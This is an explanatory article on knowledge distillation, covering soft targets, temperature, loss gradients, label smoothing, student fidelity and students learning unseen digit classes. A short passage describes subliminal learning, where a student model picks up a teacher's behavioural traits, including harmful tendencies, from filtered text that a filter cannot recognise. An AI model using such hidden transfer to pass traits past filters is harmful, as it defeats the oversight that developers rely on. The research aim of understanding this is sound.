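# Dark knowledge in distillation and the transfer of hidden traits between models

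## How distillation works

Knowledge distillation is a machine learning method for training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to save money. A very large model, or an ensemble (several models with averaged predictions), tends to be accurate but slow and expensive to run. A small student that copies its outputs can keep much of the accuracy and cost much less to run. Developers of language models also use distillation to transfer a skill from a strong model to a weaker one, and to produce more training text than human writers could supply.

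Experiments since 2015 have shown that a student model can learn more from a teacher's outputs than the answers themselves. Students have learned to recognize classes missing from their own training examples, and have picked up memorized data, biases and ownership watermarks from their teachers. Much of this extra information comes from the numbers that a classifier produces alongside its answer.

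### Logits, temperature and soft targets

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as dog, cat and car. A neural network does this in two steps. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which serve as probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a softmax with an adjustable temperature $T$:

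$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. Classifiers normally run at a temperature of $T = 1$. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, so the distribution is flatter.

Suppose that a teacher, given a photograph of a dog, computes logits of 10 for dog, 5 for cat and 0 for car.

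| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Probability at temperature 5 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

A hard label gives only the correct class. A soft target is the teacher's whole probability distribution, so it also ranks the wrong answers. For a picture of a dog, it might rank cat above car. Suppose cat is about 148 times as probable as car at temperature 1, but both probabilities are so close to zero that a student could ignore the difference with almost no increase in its loss. At temperature 5 the ratio falls to 2.7, but both probabilities are large enough to affect the loss.

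Raising the temperature adds no information, because anyone who has the exact probabilities at temperature 1 can recover the logits (up to a constant that cancels out) and compute the distribution at any other temperature. It does change how much the small probabilities affect training, and that effect depends on the loss, the number that training tries to minimize.

### The loss

The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. With $p$ for the target distribution and $q$ for the student's, it is

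$$H(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss reduces to $-\log q$, where $q$ is the student's probability for the correct class, so it penalizes the student only for lacking confidence in the right answer. A soft target gives every class a term in the loss, weighted by the teacher's probability for that class.

Many papers on distillation speak instead of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

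$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} = H(p, q) - H(p)$$

The last term, $H(p)$, is the entropy of the target, which measures how spread out the target is. The teacher does not change while the student trains, so $H(p)$ is constant, and minimizing cross-entropy gives the same student as minimizing KL divergence. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distilling language models, can therefore describe the 2015 method as training on KL divergence, although Hinton and colleagues wrote of cross-entropy.

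Entropy also gives a rough measure of the temperature's effect. In natural-log units, the entropy of the example's soft target is 0.04 at temperature 1 and 0.83 at temperature 5; three equal probabilities would give 1.10. According to Hinton and colleagues, high-entropy targets provide much more information per training case than hard labels, and they make the training signal vary less between cases. The student therefore often needs less data than the teacher did.

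### One run from start to finish

An engineer first trains the teacher as usual, on hard labels. The engineer then chooses a transfer set, the inputs on which the student will learn to match the teacher. This can be the teacher's own training set or a separate collection, and the inputs need no labels because the teacher supplies the targets. The engineer runs the teacher over the transfer set at a high temperature and saves the output distributions.

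The student then processes the same inputs at the same temperature. For each input, calculus gives the direction in which each of its logits should move. The slope of the loss with respect to logit $z_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

and training moves the logit the opposite way. If the student gives a class too much probability, its logit goes down; if too little, it goes up.

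Suppose a half-trained student gives the dog photograph logits of 6 for dog, 3 for cat and 3 for car. It classifies the photograph correctly but rates cat and car as equally likely. Under the hard label, the gap $q_i - p_i$ is 0.045 for both wrong classes, so training pushes both logits down equally and the student doesn't learn to rank one above the other. Soft targets at temperature 1 barely help, because the gaps are 0.039 for cat and 0.045 for car. At temperature 5, the gaps are 0.017 and 0.172, so training pushes the car logit down ten times as hard as the cat logit, and the student begins to learn the teacher's ranking of cat above car.

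Hinton and colleagues found that when correct labels are available, it helps to add a second loss, the ordinary cross-entropy with the hard label at temperature 1, usually with a considerably lower weight. A small student cannot match the soft targets exactly, and the second loss shifts its errors toward the correct answer. The gradients from the soft targets shrink roughly as $1/T^2$, so engineers multiply the soft loss by $T^2$ to keep the balance between the two losses roughly constant when the temperature changes. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

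Hinton and colleagues tried this on a speech recognizer with 14,000 output classes, a slightly outdated version of the one in Android voice search. They trained ten models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. The baseline model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, and the averaged predictions of the ten reached 61.1%. A single student of the original size, trained on those averages, reached 60.8%, so it kept most of the gain from using ten models.

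These figures measure accuracy, not fidelity, which is how closely a student's outputs match its teacher's. An accurate student can still give different outputs from its teacher on many inputs, and one that matches its teacher closely can reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

### Where the method came from

Distillation developed directly from *Model Compression*, a 2006 paper by Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil. They used a large ensemble to label synthetic data, then used that data to train small neural networks, some with about a thousandth of the ensemble's parameters. Ba and Caruana extended this method in 2014 by training the student on the teacher's logits, with the squared difference between the two sets of logits as the loss. Their shallow students became as accurate as some deep networks, but the same shallow networks did not reach that accuracy when trained directly on the original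 labels.

The 2015 paper added the temperature and popularized the word "distillation"; *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis from the same year, traces the term "knowledge distillation" to it. It also absorbed the older approach. If the temperature is high compared with the logits, and one shifts both sets of logits to average zero on each input, the slope of the loss becomes approximately

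$$\frac{1}{NT^2}(z_i - v_i)$$

where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit and $N$ the number of classes. Apart from a constant factor, that is the slope of a squared difference between logits, so logit matching is distillation at a very high temperature.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used the phrase "dark knowledge" in a talk of that title, *Dark knowledge*, for what softened outputs reveal about an ensemble. It has come to mean the information about how a teacher generalizes that is contained in the relative probabilities of its wrong answers. The talk's slides also recommend thinking about distillation in terms of the function from input to output that the models compute, rather than the individual models and their parameters. On that view, the student's weights don't need to be related to the teacher's. The weights of a small student could hardly be related to those of a large ensemble, but with language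 models the relation between student and teacher weights becomes relevant.

### Distilling language models

A language model is a classifier with a very large number of classes, one for each token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the text so far, it computes a logit for every token, and the softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token. Distillation therefore works almost the same way as it does for other classifiers. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the classifier's loss at each position in a translated sentence, with the teacher's distribution over the vocabulary as the target, and summed the losses.

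Training on soft targets requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders often lack. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling proprietary models, assumes that in practice only generated text is available from systems such as GPT-5 and Claude. Researchers call this the black-box setting. In the white-box setting, they can read the teacher's probabilities or internal activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, explains that in the black-box setting the soft target is replaced by a hard label on the token the teacher produced, so distillation becomes ordinary training on the teacher's text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, accordingly distinguishes "soft" from "hard" distillation.

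In principle, the teacher's preferences among unlikely words remain in its text as frequencies. Suppose the three probabilities in the example at temperature 1 belonged to three possible next words. A thousand samples from the teacher would contain "cat" about seven times and, about 95% of the time, would not contain "car" at all. The average loss over many samples approaches the cross-entropy with the full distribution, and Kim and Rush mention sampling as one way to estimate it. In practice, the same context seldom recurs in a training set, so the student typically sees only one sample from each distribution and has to learn any pattern across many different contexts.

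Language models also differ from the classifiers of 2015 in how their training begins. Pretraining starts from random weights and fits a model to a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a version that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to it, $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Because $B$ starts at zero, the adapted model is identical to the pretrained one when fine-tuning begins.

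Because pretraining is expensive, many fine-tuned models descend from the same pretrained one. A teacher and student that both do so have a shared initialization, meaning that they started from the same weights. The early experiments seldom met this condition, since the student usually differed in size from the teacher. In a partial exception from 2015, Hinton and colleagues started their "specialist" image classifiers from the weights of a general one and proposed training them partly on the general model's soft targets.

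### What else a training example can teach

The apparent content of a training example is what a competent reader or an automatic filter would take it to be about. For the photograph with its hard label, the apparent content is that it shows a dog. When the target comes from a teacher, a student can learn three kinds of things from the example beyond its apparent content.

**Facts about the task.** The soft target shows that this dog looks more like a cat than a car. Any good teacher would give roughly the same ranking, because it reflects how dogs, cats and cars look. Engineers want this information, and it can teach a student a surprising amount. One of the 2015 students learned to recognize a handwritten digit that was missing from its transfer set.

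A teacher's outputs can reveal facts about its training data. Classifiers are often more confident on inputs from their own training set than on new ones, so a probability of 0.993 for dog may be a sign that the teacher trained on that photograph. Language models can also reproduce passages of their training text. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that these passages may include sensitive personal information, even when the synthetic text was generated to protect privacy.

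A teacher's ranking of the wrong answers can reflect facts about the teacher itself. Two equally accurate teachers with the same training data can rank the wrong answers differently because they started from different random weights or because someone deliberately altered one of them. These facts include ownership marks and traits, meaning behavioural dispositions such as a preference, a habit of refusing certain requests or a tendency to give harmful answers.

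A rough way to tell the three kinds of fact apart is to imagine replacing the teacher. Facts about the task stay the same with any other competent teacher, facts about the data change with the training set, and facts about the teacher can change even when the training set does not. These categories overlap. A social bias usually comes from the training data, but once the model has learned it, it is also a trait of the model, and a student can inherit it without seeing any of the text that produced it.

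The distinction matters most for filtering, because a filter can only remove what it can recognize, and the apparent content of an example may not reveal the teacher's data or dispositions. The hardest case is subliminal learning, a 2025 finding that a student language model can acquire a teacher's trait from filtered text unrelated to that trait. The student learns about the teacher itself, even though it receives only sampled tokens.

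## What the probabilities of wrong answers carry

Some of a classifier's possible mistakes are much more likely than others. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier will almost never mistake a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. The classifier learns these relative probabilities while learning to name the correct class, even though the labels don't include them.

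Dark knowledge consists of ratios like this one. If a teacher gives two wrong classes the logits $v_i$ and $v_j$ and the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, then

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{v_i - v_j}{T}\right)$$

so the ratio depends only on the temperature and the gap between the two logits. The total probability of all the wrong answers is a separate quantity, which measures how unsure the teacher is of the correct one. Two teachers can each give the wrong answers 5% in total and divide that 5% completely differently. Much of the disagreement about why distillation works is over whether the student benefits from the division or from the total.

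The ratios also differ between images of the same class. In another example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher rates 3 as a thousand times more likely than 7 for one handwritten 2, with probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, and reverses the two for another 2. For the first 2, a temperature of 20 shrinks the thousandfold ratio between 3 and 7 to 1.4 and makes the correct answer only twice as probable as the 3, so all three classes affect training. The slides of their talk show softened outputs for three handwritten 2s: one resembles a 1 and not much else, another resembles 0, 3, 7 and 8, and the third resembles 4 and 7.

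### Deriving the gradient

A short calculation yields the formula given earlier for the slope of the loss. The loss is $C = -\sum_j p_j \log q_j$, and the softmax gives

$$\log q_j = \frac{z_j}{T} - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k/T)$$

Raising the student's logit $z_i$ changes the first term only when $j = i$, but it changes the second term for every class. With $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise,

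$$\frac{\partial \log q_j}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}(\delta_{ij} - q_i)$$

The teacher's probabilities sum to 1, so weighting by $p_j$ and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial z_i} = -\frac{1}{T}\Big(p_i - q_i \sum_j p_j\Big) = \frac{1}{T}(q_i - p_i)$$

Adding the same constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so one can shift both sets of logits to average zero on each input. At a high temperature, every $z_i/T$ is small and $\exp(x)$ is close to $1 + x$. With $N$ classes, the denominator of the softmax is then close to $N$, because the centered logits cancel out in the sum, and

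$$q_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{z_i}{T}\right), \qquad p_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{v_i}{T}\right)$$

Substituting these into the slope gives $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, the earlier result that makes logit matching a special case of distillation.

One factor of $1/T$ comes from dividing the logits by $T$ inside the softmax. The other arises because raising $T$ flattens both distributions, which brings $q_i$ and $p_i$ closer together. The hard-label loss is computed at temperature 1, so its gradient has neither factor. Without the $T^2$ correction, raising the temperature from 20 to 40 would cut the gradient from the soft targets to about a quarter.

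In the earlier example of the dog photograph, the teacher's logits were 10, 5 and 0 for dog, cat and car, and the half-trained student's were 6, 3 and 3. After centering, the differences $z_i - v_i$ are −3, −1 and 4. At temperature 50, the exact gaps $q_i - p_i$ are −0.020, −0.006 and 0.026, and the approximation gives −0.020, −0.007 and 0.027. The gap for cat was positive at temperature 5, so training lowered the cat logit slightly. At temperature 50 the gap is negative and training raises the logit, because every difference between logits now counts equally.

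At lower temperatures, distillation gives much less weight to matching logits far below the average. Hinton and colleagues noted that this could help, because the teacher's own training hardly constrains those logits and they may be mostly noise, but that it could also hurt, because they may contain useful information. In their experiments, the best temperature depended on the size of the student. Students with 300 or more units in each of two layers did about equally well at every temperature above 8, while students with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

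### The digit experiment

These students trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The main comparison was between a teacher with two layers of 1,200 units each and a student with two layers of 800 each.

| Network | Training | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Small network alone | Hard labels, no regularization | 146 |
| Small network, distilled | Soft targets at temperature 20 added | 74 |
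| Teacher | Dropout, weight constraints, shifted images | 67 |

Regularization means any change to training that makes a model less likely to fit chance patterns in its training set. The teacher was heavily regularized, including with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Its designers also shifted its training images by up to two pixels. Although the student's training images were not shifted, it made only 7 more errors than the teacher, compared with 79 more for the small network trained without distillation.

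This result shows that soft targets help, but not which part of them caused the improvement. The small network made its 146 errors when trained without regularization, so almost any measure against overfitting might have reduced them. The slides call soft targets "a VERY good regularizer" because they prevent the model from being too sure.

The speech recognizer provides better evidence that soft targets also transfer information. Hinton and colleagues trained a new model on 3% of the speech data. With hard labels, it peaked at 44.5% of frames correct and then got much worse. With soft targets from a teacher trained on all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the teacher's 58.9%. Regularization alone seems unlikely to make up for the missing 97% of the data, although the slides include no comparison with another regularizer.

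### Shuffling the wrong answers

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues tested the similarity explanation more directly in *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018) by keeping the teacher's probabilities but assigning them to the wrong classes. They first showed that distillation can help even without compression, since students with the same architecture as their teachers often became more accurate than the teachers. The networks were DenseNets, a type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

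They then removed information from the soft targets in two ways. The first left the teacher's top probability alone and randomly permuted the others, so the targets for an image of a dog might now give "truck" the second-highest probability. The second discarded the wrong-class probabilities and trained on the ordinary labels, weighting each example by the teacher's top probability, so examples the teacher was unsure about counted for less. The table gives test error in percent.

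| Parameters | Teacher | Full soft targets | Permuted wrong answers | Confidence weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Full soft targets reduced the error by an average of 0.99 percentage points across the four networks, and permuted ones reduced it by 0.38. So roughly two fifths of the benefit remained when the targets no longer contained information about which classes resembled each other. The confidence weights reduced the error by only 0.11 points on average and increased it for the largest network.

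The remaining three fifths may overstate the value of class similarity, because permuted targets are misleading. A student taught that dogs resemble trucks may do worse than one taught nothing about resemblance. A fairer control would give all the wrong classes the same probability.

### Distillation as label smoothing

Label smoothing does exactly that. It mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution, so the correct class might get 0.9 plus a small share of the remaining 0.1, which is spread evenly over all classes. If $y$ is the hard label, $u$ the uniform distribution and $\alpha$ the weight of the mixture, the loss is, up to a constant,

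$$(1-\alpha)H(y, q) + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Yuan, Tay and colleagues pointed out in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) that replacing $u$ with the teacher's distribution gives the usual distillation loss at temperature 1. They concluded that distillation is label smoothing with a learned distribution. *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites Tang and colleagues' *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) for the similar view that distillation is an adaptive version of label smoothing.

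Yuan and colleagues tested the idea with teachers that should have been little help. When MobileNetV2 taught ResNet18, a stronger network, ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 75.87% to 77.28%. They also stopped training a ResNet18 after one pass through the data, when it was only 15.48% accurate. As a teacher, it still improved MobileNetV2's accuracy by 2.27 points, compared with 2.67 for a fully trained ResNet18. However, it had already learned something about the data. With 100 classes, 15% is about fifteen times better than guessing, and a network at that stage may already confuse similar classes more often than dissimilar ones.

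Their most informative test replaced the teacher network with a hand-written distribution. It gives the correct class 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes, and they softened it at a temperature of 20 or more. With 100 classes and a temperature of 20, the correct class gets about 1.6% and each wrong class about 1%. This target contains no information about class similarity. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-100, in percent.

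| Student | Labels alone | Label smoothing | Handmade teacher | Trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 69.32 | 70.88 | 71.05 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 70.83 | 72.09 | 72.05 |
| ResNet18 | 75.87 | 77.26 | 77.36 | 77.19 |

The handmade teacher matched the trained ones. It also beat ordinary label smoothing for the two smaller students, even though both methods treat all wrong classes alike. A trained teacher's advantage over label smoothing is therefore not by itself evidence that similarities between classes matter. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the trained teacher did better than the handmade one for all four students, but only by 0.06 to 0.26 points.

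All these students also had the correct labels, so the experiments show only that similarity information adds little accuracy to a well-regularized student that already has labels. The targets may still contain that information, and a student may still be able to learn it. Uniform smoothing, for example, could not teach a student to recognize a digit missing from its transfer set.

*Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) argued that distillation is not equivalent to label smoothing, because smoothed labels push a model toward less certain answers, whereas a confident teacher can make its student more certain. Its experiments measured the entropy of the models' outputs on four classification tasks. They used only one random seed, so the exact accuracies are less reliable, but a single case in which distillation lowers the entropy is enough to refute a strict equivalence.

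### What happens when the teacher is smoothed

If information about class similarities helps students, a teacher that has lost it should produce worse students. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton reported this effect in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a test error of 0.59%, but its student's error was 0.91%. In the 2015 digit experiment, the teacher's error was 0.67% and the student's was 0.74%.

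They explained the result by looking at activations in the layer just before the logits. With hard labels, the examples of a class form a broad cluster, and an image can lie closer to one wrong class than to another. Label smoothing pulls the examples into a tight cluster equally distant from every other class, so the teacher no longer distinguishes a 2 that looks like a 3 from a 2 that looks like a 7.

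The same numbers also support the regularization account. If they are comparable with the 2015 results, in which the small network trained alone had an error of 1.46%, the student distilled from the smoothed teacher still got about three quarters of the usual benefit.

In *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), Shen and colleagues disputed this conclusion. They reproduced the tight clusters but found that smoothing also moved the clusters of similar classes further apart. A teacher that separates similar classes more clearly could help its student with the hardest distinctions. They maintained that smoothing does not harm students' predictive performance.

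The disagreement may come down partly to temperature. According to *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022), when students learn from smoothed teachers at high temperatures, their internal representations of a class drift toward those of similar classes. If so, smoothing the teacher could be harmful only at high temperatures.

### Soft targets as better labels

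Another explanation treats the hard label as a noisy measurement. Suppose a badly written digit is a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 7 with probability 0.3, given everything visible in the image. Statisticians call these the Bayes class probabilities. The dataset contains only one label for the image, which amounts to a random draw from these probabilities.

Suppose also that the student's current loss would be 0.5 if the label were 1 and 2.0 if it were 7. Its expected loss is then 0.95. With a hard label, the measured loss is either 0.5 or 2.0, depending on which label is drawn, and its variance is about 0.47. If a teacher supplied the exact probabilities, the measured loss would be 0.95 every time. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) proved that, for any fixed student, the loss measured with the true probabilities has the same average as the loss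 measured with hard labels, and its variance is never higher.

Real teachers only estimate the true probabilities. If $\tilde{R}$ is the student's average loss on $N$ training inputs with the teacher's targets and $R$ is its true expected loss, Menon and colleagues showed that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{R} - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathbb{V}\big[p^t(x)^\top \ell(x)\big] + O\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p^t(x) - p^*(x)\|_2\big)^2$$

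where $p^t$ is the teacher's distribution, $p^*$ the true one and $\ell$ the list of the student's losses for each possible label. More data shrinks the first term on the right. The second depends on how far the teacher is from the true probabilities, and no amount of extra student data removes it.

This predicts that a more accurate teacher can be a worse one, since a model can choose the right class and still be badly overconfident. Menon and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 teachers of 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Accuracy rose with depth, but the teachers' probabilities got worse beyond 14 layers, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a synthetic two-class task with known probabilities, they distorted the teacher's confidence without changing its answers or accuracy. The student did best with the undistorted probabilities.

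Their account also covers label smoothing, which is a crude estimate of the true probabilities. It introduces bias because it gives every wrong class the same probability, and the wrong classes are rarely all equally likely. But it also makes the targets less variable, which can outweigh the bias.

*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objected that the lower variance does not itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. Menon and colleagues did connect lower variance to a tighter bound on the student's expected loss, though they acknowledged that their bounds might be loose. Later work has looked for the effect in the training process. Networks learn from small random batches of examples, so near the end of training their weights fluctuate around a good solution. *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction* (2023) found that distillation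 only partly reduces these fluctuations, because the teacher's errors bias each step. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reported that teachers whose probabilities were closer to the true ones gave students higher accuracy and steadier training. It recommended Bayesian networks as teachers, since their probabilities tend to be more realistic.

*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) describes a further limit on the benefit. When a model has fewer parameters than training examples, the best possible teacher is the true set of parameters, and distillation cannot beat direct supervision, but a well-chosen teacher can reduce the student's error when there are more parameters than examples.

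### Which explanations are compatible

Most of these explanations can be true together. A soft target can regularize a student, reduce the noise in its labels and teach it which classes look alike, and how much each effect matters depends on the task. Class similarity cannot be the only reason for the gain in accuracy, because permuted and handmade targets also help. But correctly assigned probabilities beat permuted ones in all four DenseNets, so distillation cannot be only label smoothing either.

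The statistical account does not easily explain the digit experiment. Almost every MNIST image has one clearly correct label, so its true class probabilities are nearly identical to the hard label and there is little noise to remove, yet soft targets still halved the errors. The difference between probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$ is probably better understood as information about the function the teacher computes than as an estimate of how often a 2 is really a 3.

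Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, analyzed a case in which only information about the function matters. Their teacher and student are linear classifiers with two classes. With only one wrong answer, there are no ratios between wrong answers, but the teacher's confidence still varies from input to input. The teacher computes the logit $w_*^\top x$, where $w_*$ is its list of weights, and converts it into a probability. Because this conversion is reversible, each soft label gives one linear equation in the unknown weights, while a hard label would give only the side of the boundary on which the input falls. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions, $d$ training examples are almost always enough to determine every weight, and Phuong and Lampert proved that gradient descent finds them. With fewer examples, the student learns the part of $w_*$ that lies in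 the directions covered by its data.

A teacher's confidence can therefore do more than regularize the student. In this simple case, it provides enough information for the student to copy the teacher exactly, including any peculiarities unrelated to the task.

### Accuracy without fidelity

Deep networks are much harder to copy. The born-again students were evidence of this, because a student that outperforms its teacher can't be a perfect copy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured fidelity directly, mainly as the percentage of test images for which student and teacher predict the same class.

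"Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?" (Stanton et al., 2021) shows that a student can faithfully copy a small network. The researchers trained a digit classifier on 200 images, to about 85% accuracy, and distilled it into a network with the same architecture using up to several hundred thousand images. The student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images and was no more accurate. With a larger network, ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100, agreement stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images. Adding images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy, because the student had been better than its teacher. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, adding images raised both agreement and accuracy, because the student had a better model to copy.

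A student's agreement with its teacher can exaggerate how much it learned from that particular teacher. Two accurate models agree on many images just because both are right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues used the same procedure to distill other students from an unrelated teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the agreement therefore came from facts about the task that any competent teacher would provide.

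Students failed to match their teachers mainly because of difficulties with optimization. Lack of capacity was not the cause, because students with the same architecture as their teachers also failed. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. It could reach nearly 100% agreement if its starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, training settled on a worse solution.

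Stanton and colleagues also tried a shared initialization, starting the student from the weights that the teacher had before training. Over ten trials, these students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with random starting weights. Their internal activations were slightly more similar to the teacher's, but their outputs were not. This is evidence that a shared initialization does not generally improve fidelity when both models train extensively on the same task. It might still help to transfer one specific trait, since an average over ordinary test images could easily miss that effect.

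Fidelity, the student's agreement with its teacher, may matter more when data is scarce. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested students with the same architecture as their teachers on datasets of different sizes. The more distillation increased fidelity, the more it tended to improve accuracy, although fidelity never reached 100%.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the responses of teacher and student language models on mathematical reasoning and instruction following, measuring overlap in wording and similarity in meaning. Distillation made students resemble their teachers more than ordinary fine-tuning did. But this resemblance correlated only weakly with the students' performance, and the correlation was not statistically significant, so a student's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much of its teacher's behavior it has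 copied.

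## Learning a class the student never saw

In their digit experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the transfer set used to train the student, to see whether it could learn a class from its teacher's outputs alone. The teacher had learned all ten digits, and the student still had an output for each.

The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test images, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognized about 87% of the threes even though it had never seen one in training. Most of its errors came from a low bias for class 3. The bias is a constant that the last layer adds to a class's logit whatever the image. Raising it by 3.5 cut the total to 109 errors, with 14 on threes, so the student got 98.6% of the threes right, but errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

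In a harsher version, Hinton and colleagues used a transfer set containing only 7s and 8s. About a fifth of the test images show one of these digits, so a student that only ever answered 7 or 8 would be wrong about 80% of the time. This student was wrong 47.3% of the time, and 13.2% after they lowered its biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6. In their slides, they call the result for 3s "very surprising" and this one "even more surprising".

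### How other digits teach the student about 3

The last layer of the student computes its logit for 3 as

$$z_3 = w_3^\top h(x) + b_3$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations in the layer before it, $w_3$ a list of weights and $b_3$ the bias. The gradient derived earlier implies that each image changes them in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability for 3 and the student's:

$$\Delta w_3 \propto (p_3 - q_3)\,h(x), \qquad \Delta b_3 \propto p_3 - q_3$$

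When the labels are hard and the training data has no 3s, $p_3$ is zero for every image while $q_3$ is always positive, so every image lowers the bias. The hidden units in these networks never have negative activations, so no image can raise any of the weights in $w_3$ either. The student therefore learns never to answer 3 without learning what a 3 looks like.

Soft targets can raise or lower the student's probability for a class it never saw. Suppose the student gives two images of a 2 the same probability of being a 3, 0.08 at temperature 20, while the teacher gives 0.10 to the one with a round top and 0.06 to the angular one. The gaps between teacher and student are +0.02 and −0.02, so their effects on the bias for 3 cancel out. The weights into the output for 3 still change, because the two images activate different hidden units. Weights from units that respond only to the round top go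 up, and weights from units that respond only to the angular shape go down. With hard labels, the gap would be −0.08 for both images, so both would lower the probability of a 3.

The student makes many such adjustments over about 54,000 images. An 8 has the two right-hand curves of a 3, a 5 has the lower one, and some 2s have the upper one. To match the teacher's outputs, the student has to learn a logit for 3 that increases with these features. A real 3 has all of them at once, so the student's logit for 3 can be higher on it than on any image in the transfer set.

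### Why the bias comes out too low

The student needs correction when it learns which features suggest a 3 but gives them too little weight, whereas a perfect copy of the teacher would need none.

Suppose a single number $f$ between 0 and 1 measures how much an image looks like a 3, and the teacher's logit for 3 is $20f - 8$. The student copies all the other logits exactly, but its logit for 3 has a slope of only 10 by the end of training. At a high temperature, training roughly matches logits, so the student learns a bias that makes its average logit for 3 on the transfer set equal to the teacher's. If the transfer set is the first three images below, the student's logit for 3 is about $10f - 4.3$.

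| Image | $f$ | Teacher's logit for 3 | Student's logit for 3 | After adding 3.5 | Highest other logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7 | 0.1 | −6 | −3.3 | 0.2 | 10 (for 7) |
| A 2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | 3.2 | 10 (for 2) |
| An 8 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 10 (for 8) |
| A real 3 | 1.0 | 12 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 6 (for 8) |

The student's mistakes on the transfer set cancel out, but the real 3 lies beyond the range of those images. The shallow slope leaves its logit 6.3 too low, so the student classifies it as an 8. Only the threshold is wrong, because the student already ranks the four images correctly by their resemblance to a 3. Adding 3.5 to the bias corrects this answer without changing the other three.

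Hard labels would lower the bias further, since they push it down on every image. They can't be the only cause of the low bias, because a reproduction that used only soft targets still needed an offset of 2.7.

The correction also makes sense in terms of class frequencies. By Bayes' rule, making a class rarer in the training data, without changing what its examples look like, lowers its ideal logit by the same amount for every image. Hinton and colleagues used this fact to adjust specialist classifiers whose training data over-represented certain classes, adding the logarithm of the over-representation to the logit of the class that covered everything else. For a class that is missing altogether, the formula gives an infinite correction, so the offset has to be found another way.

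### Tuning on the test set, and reproductions

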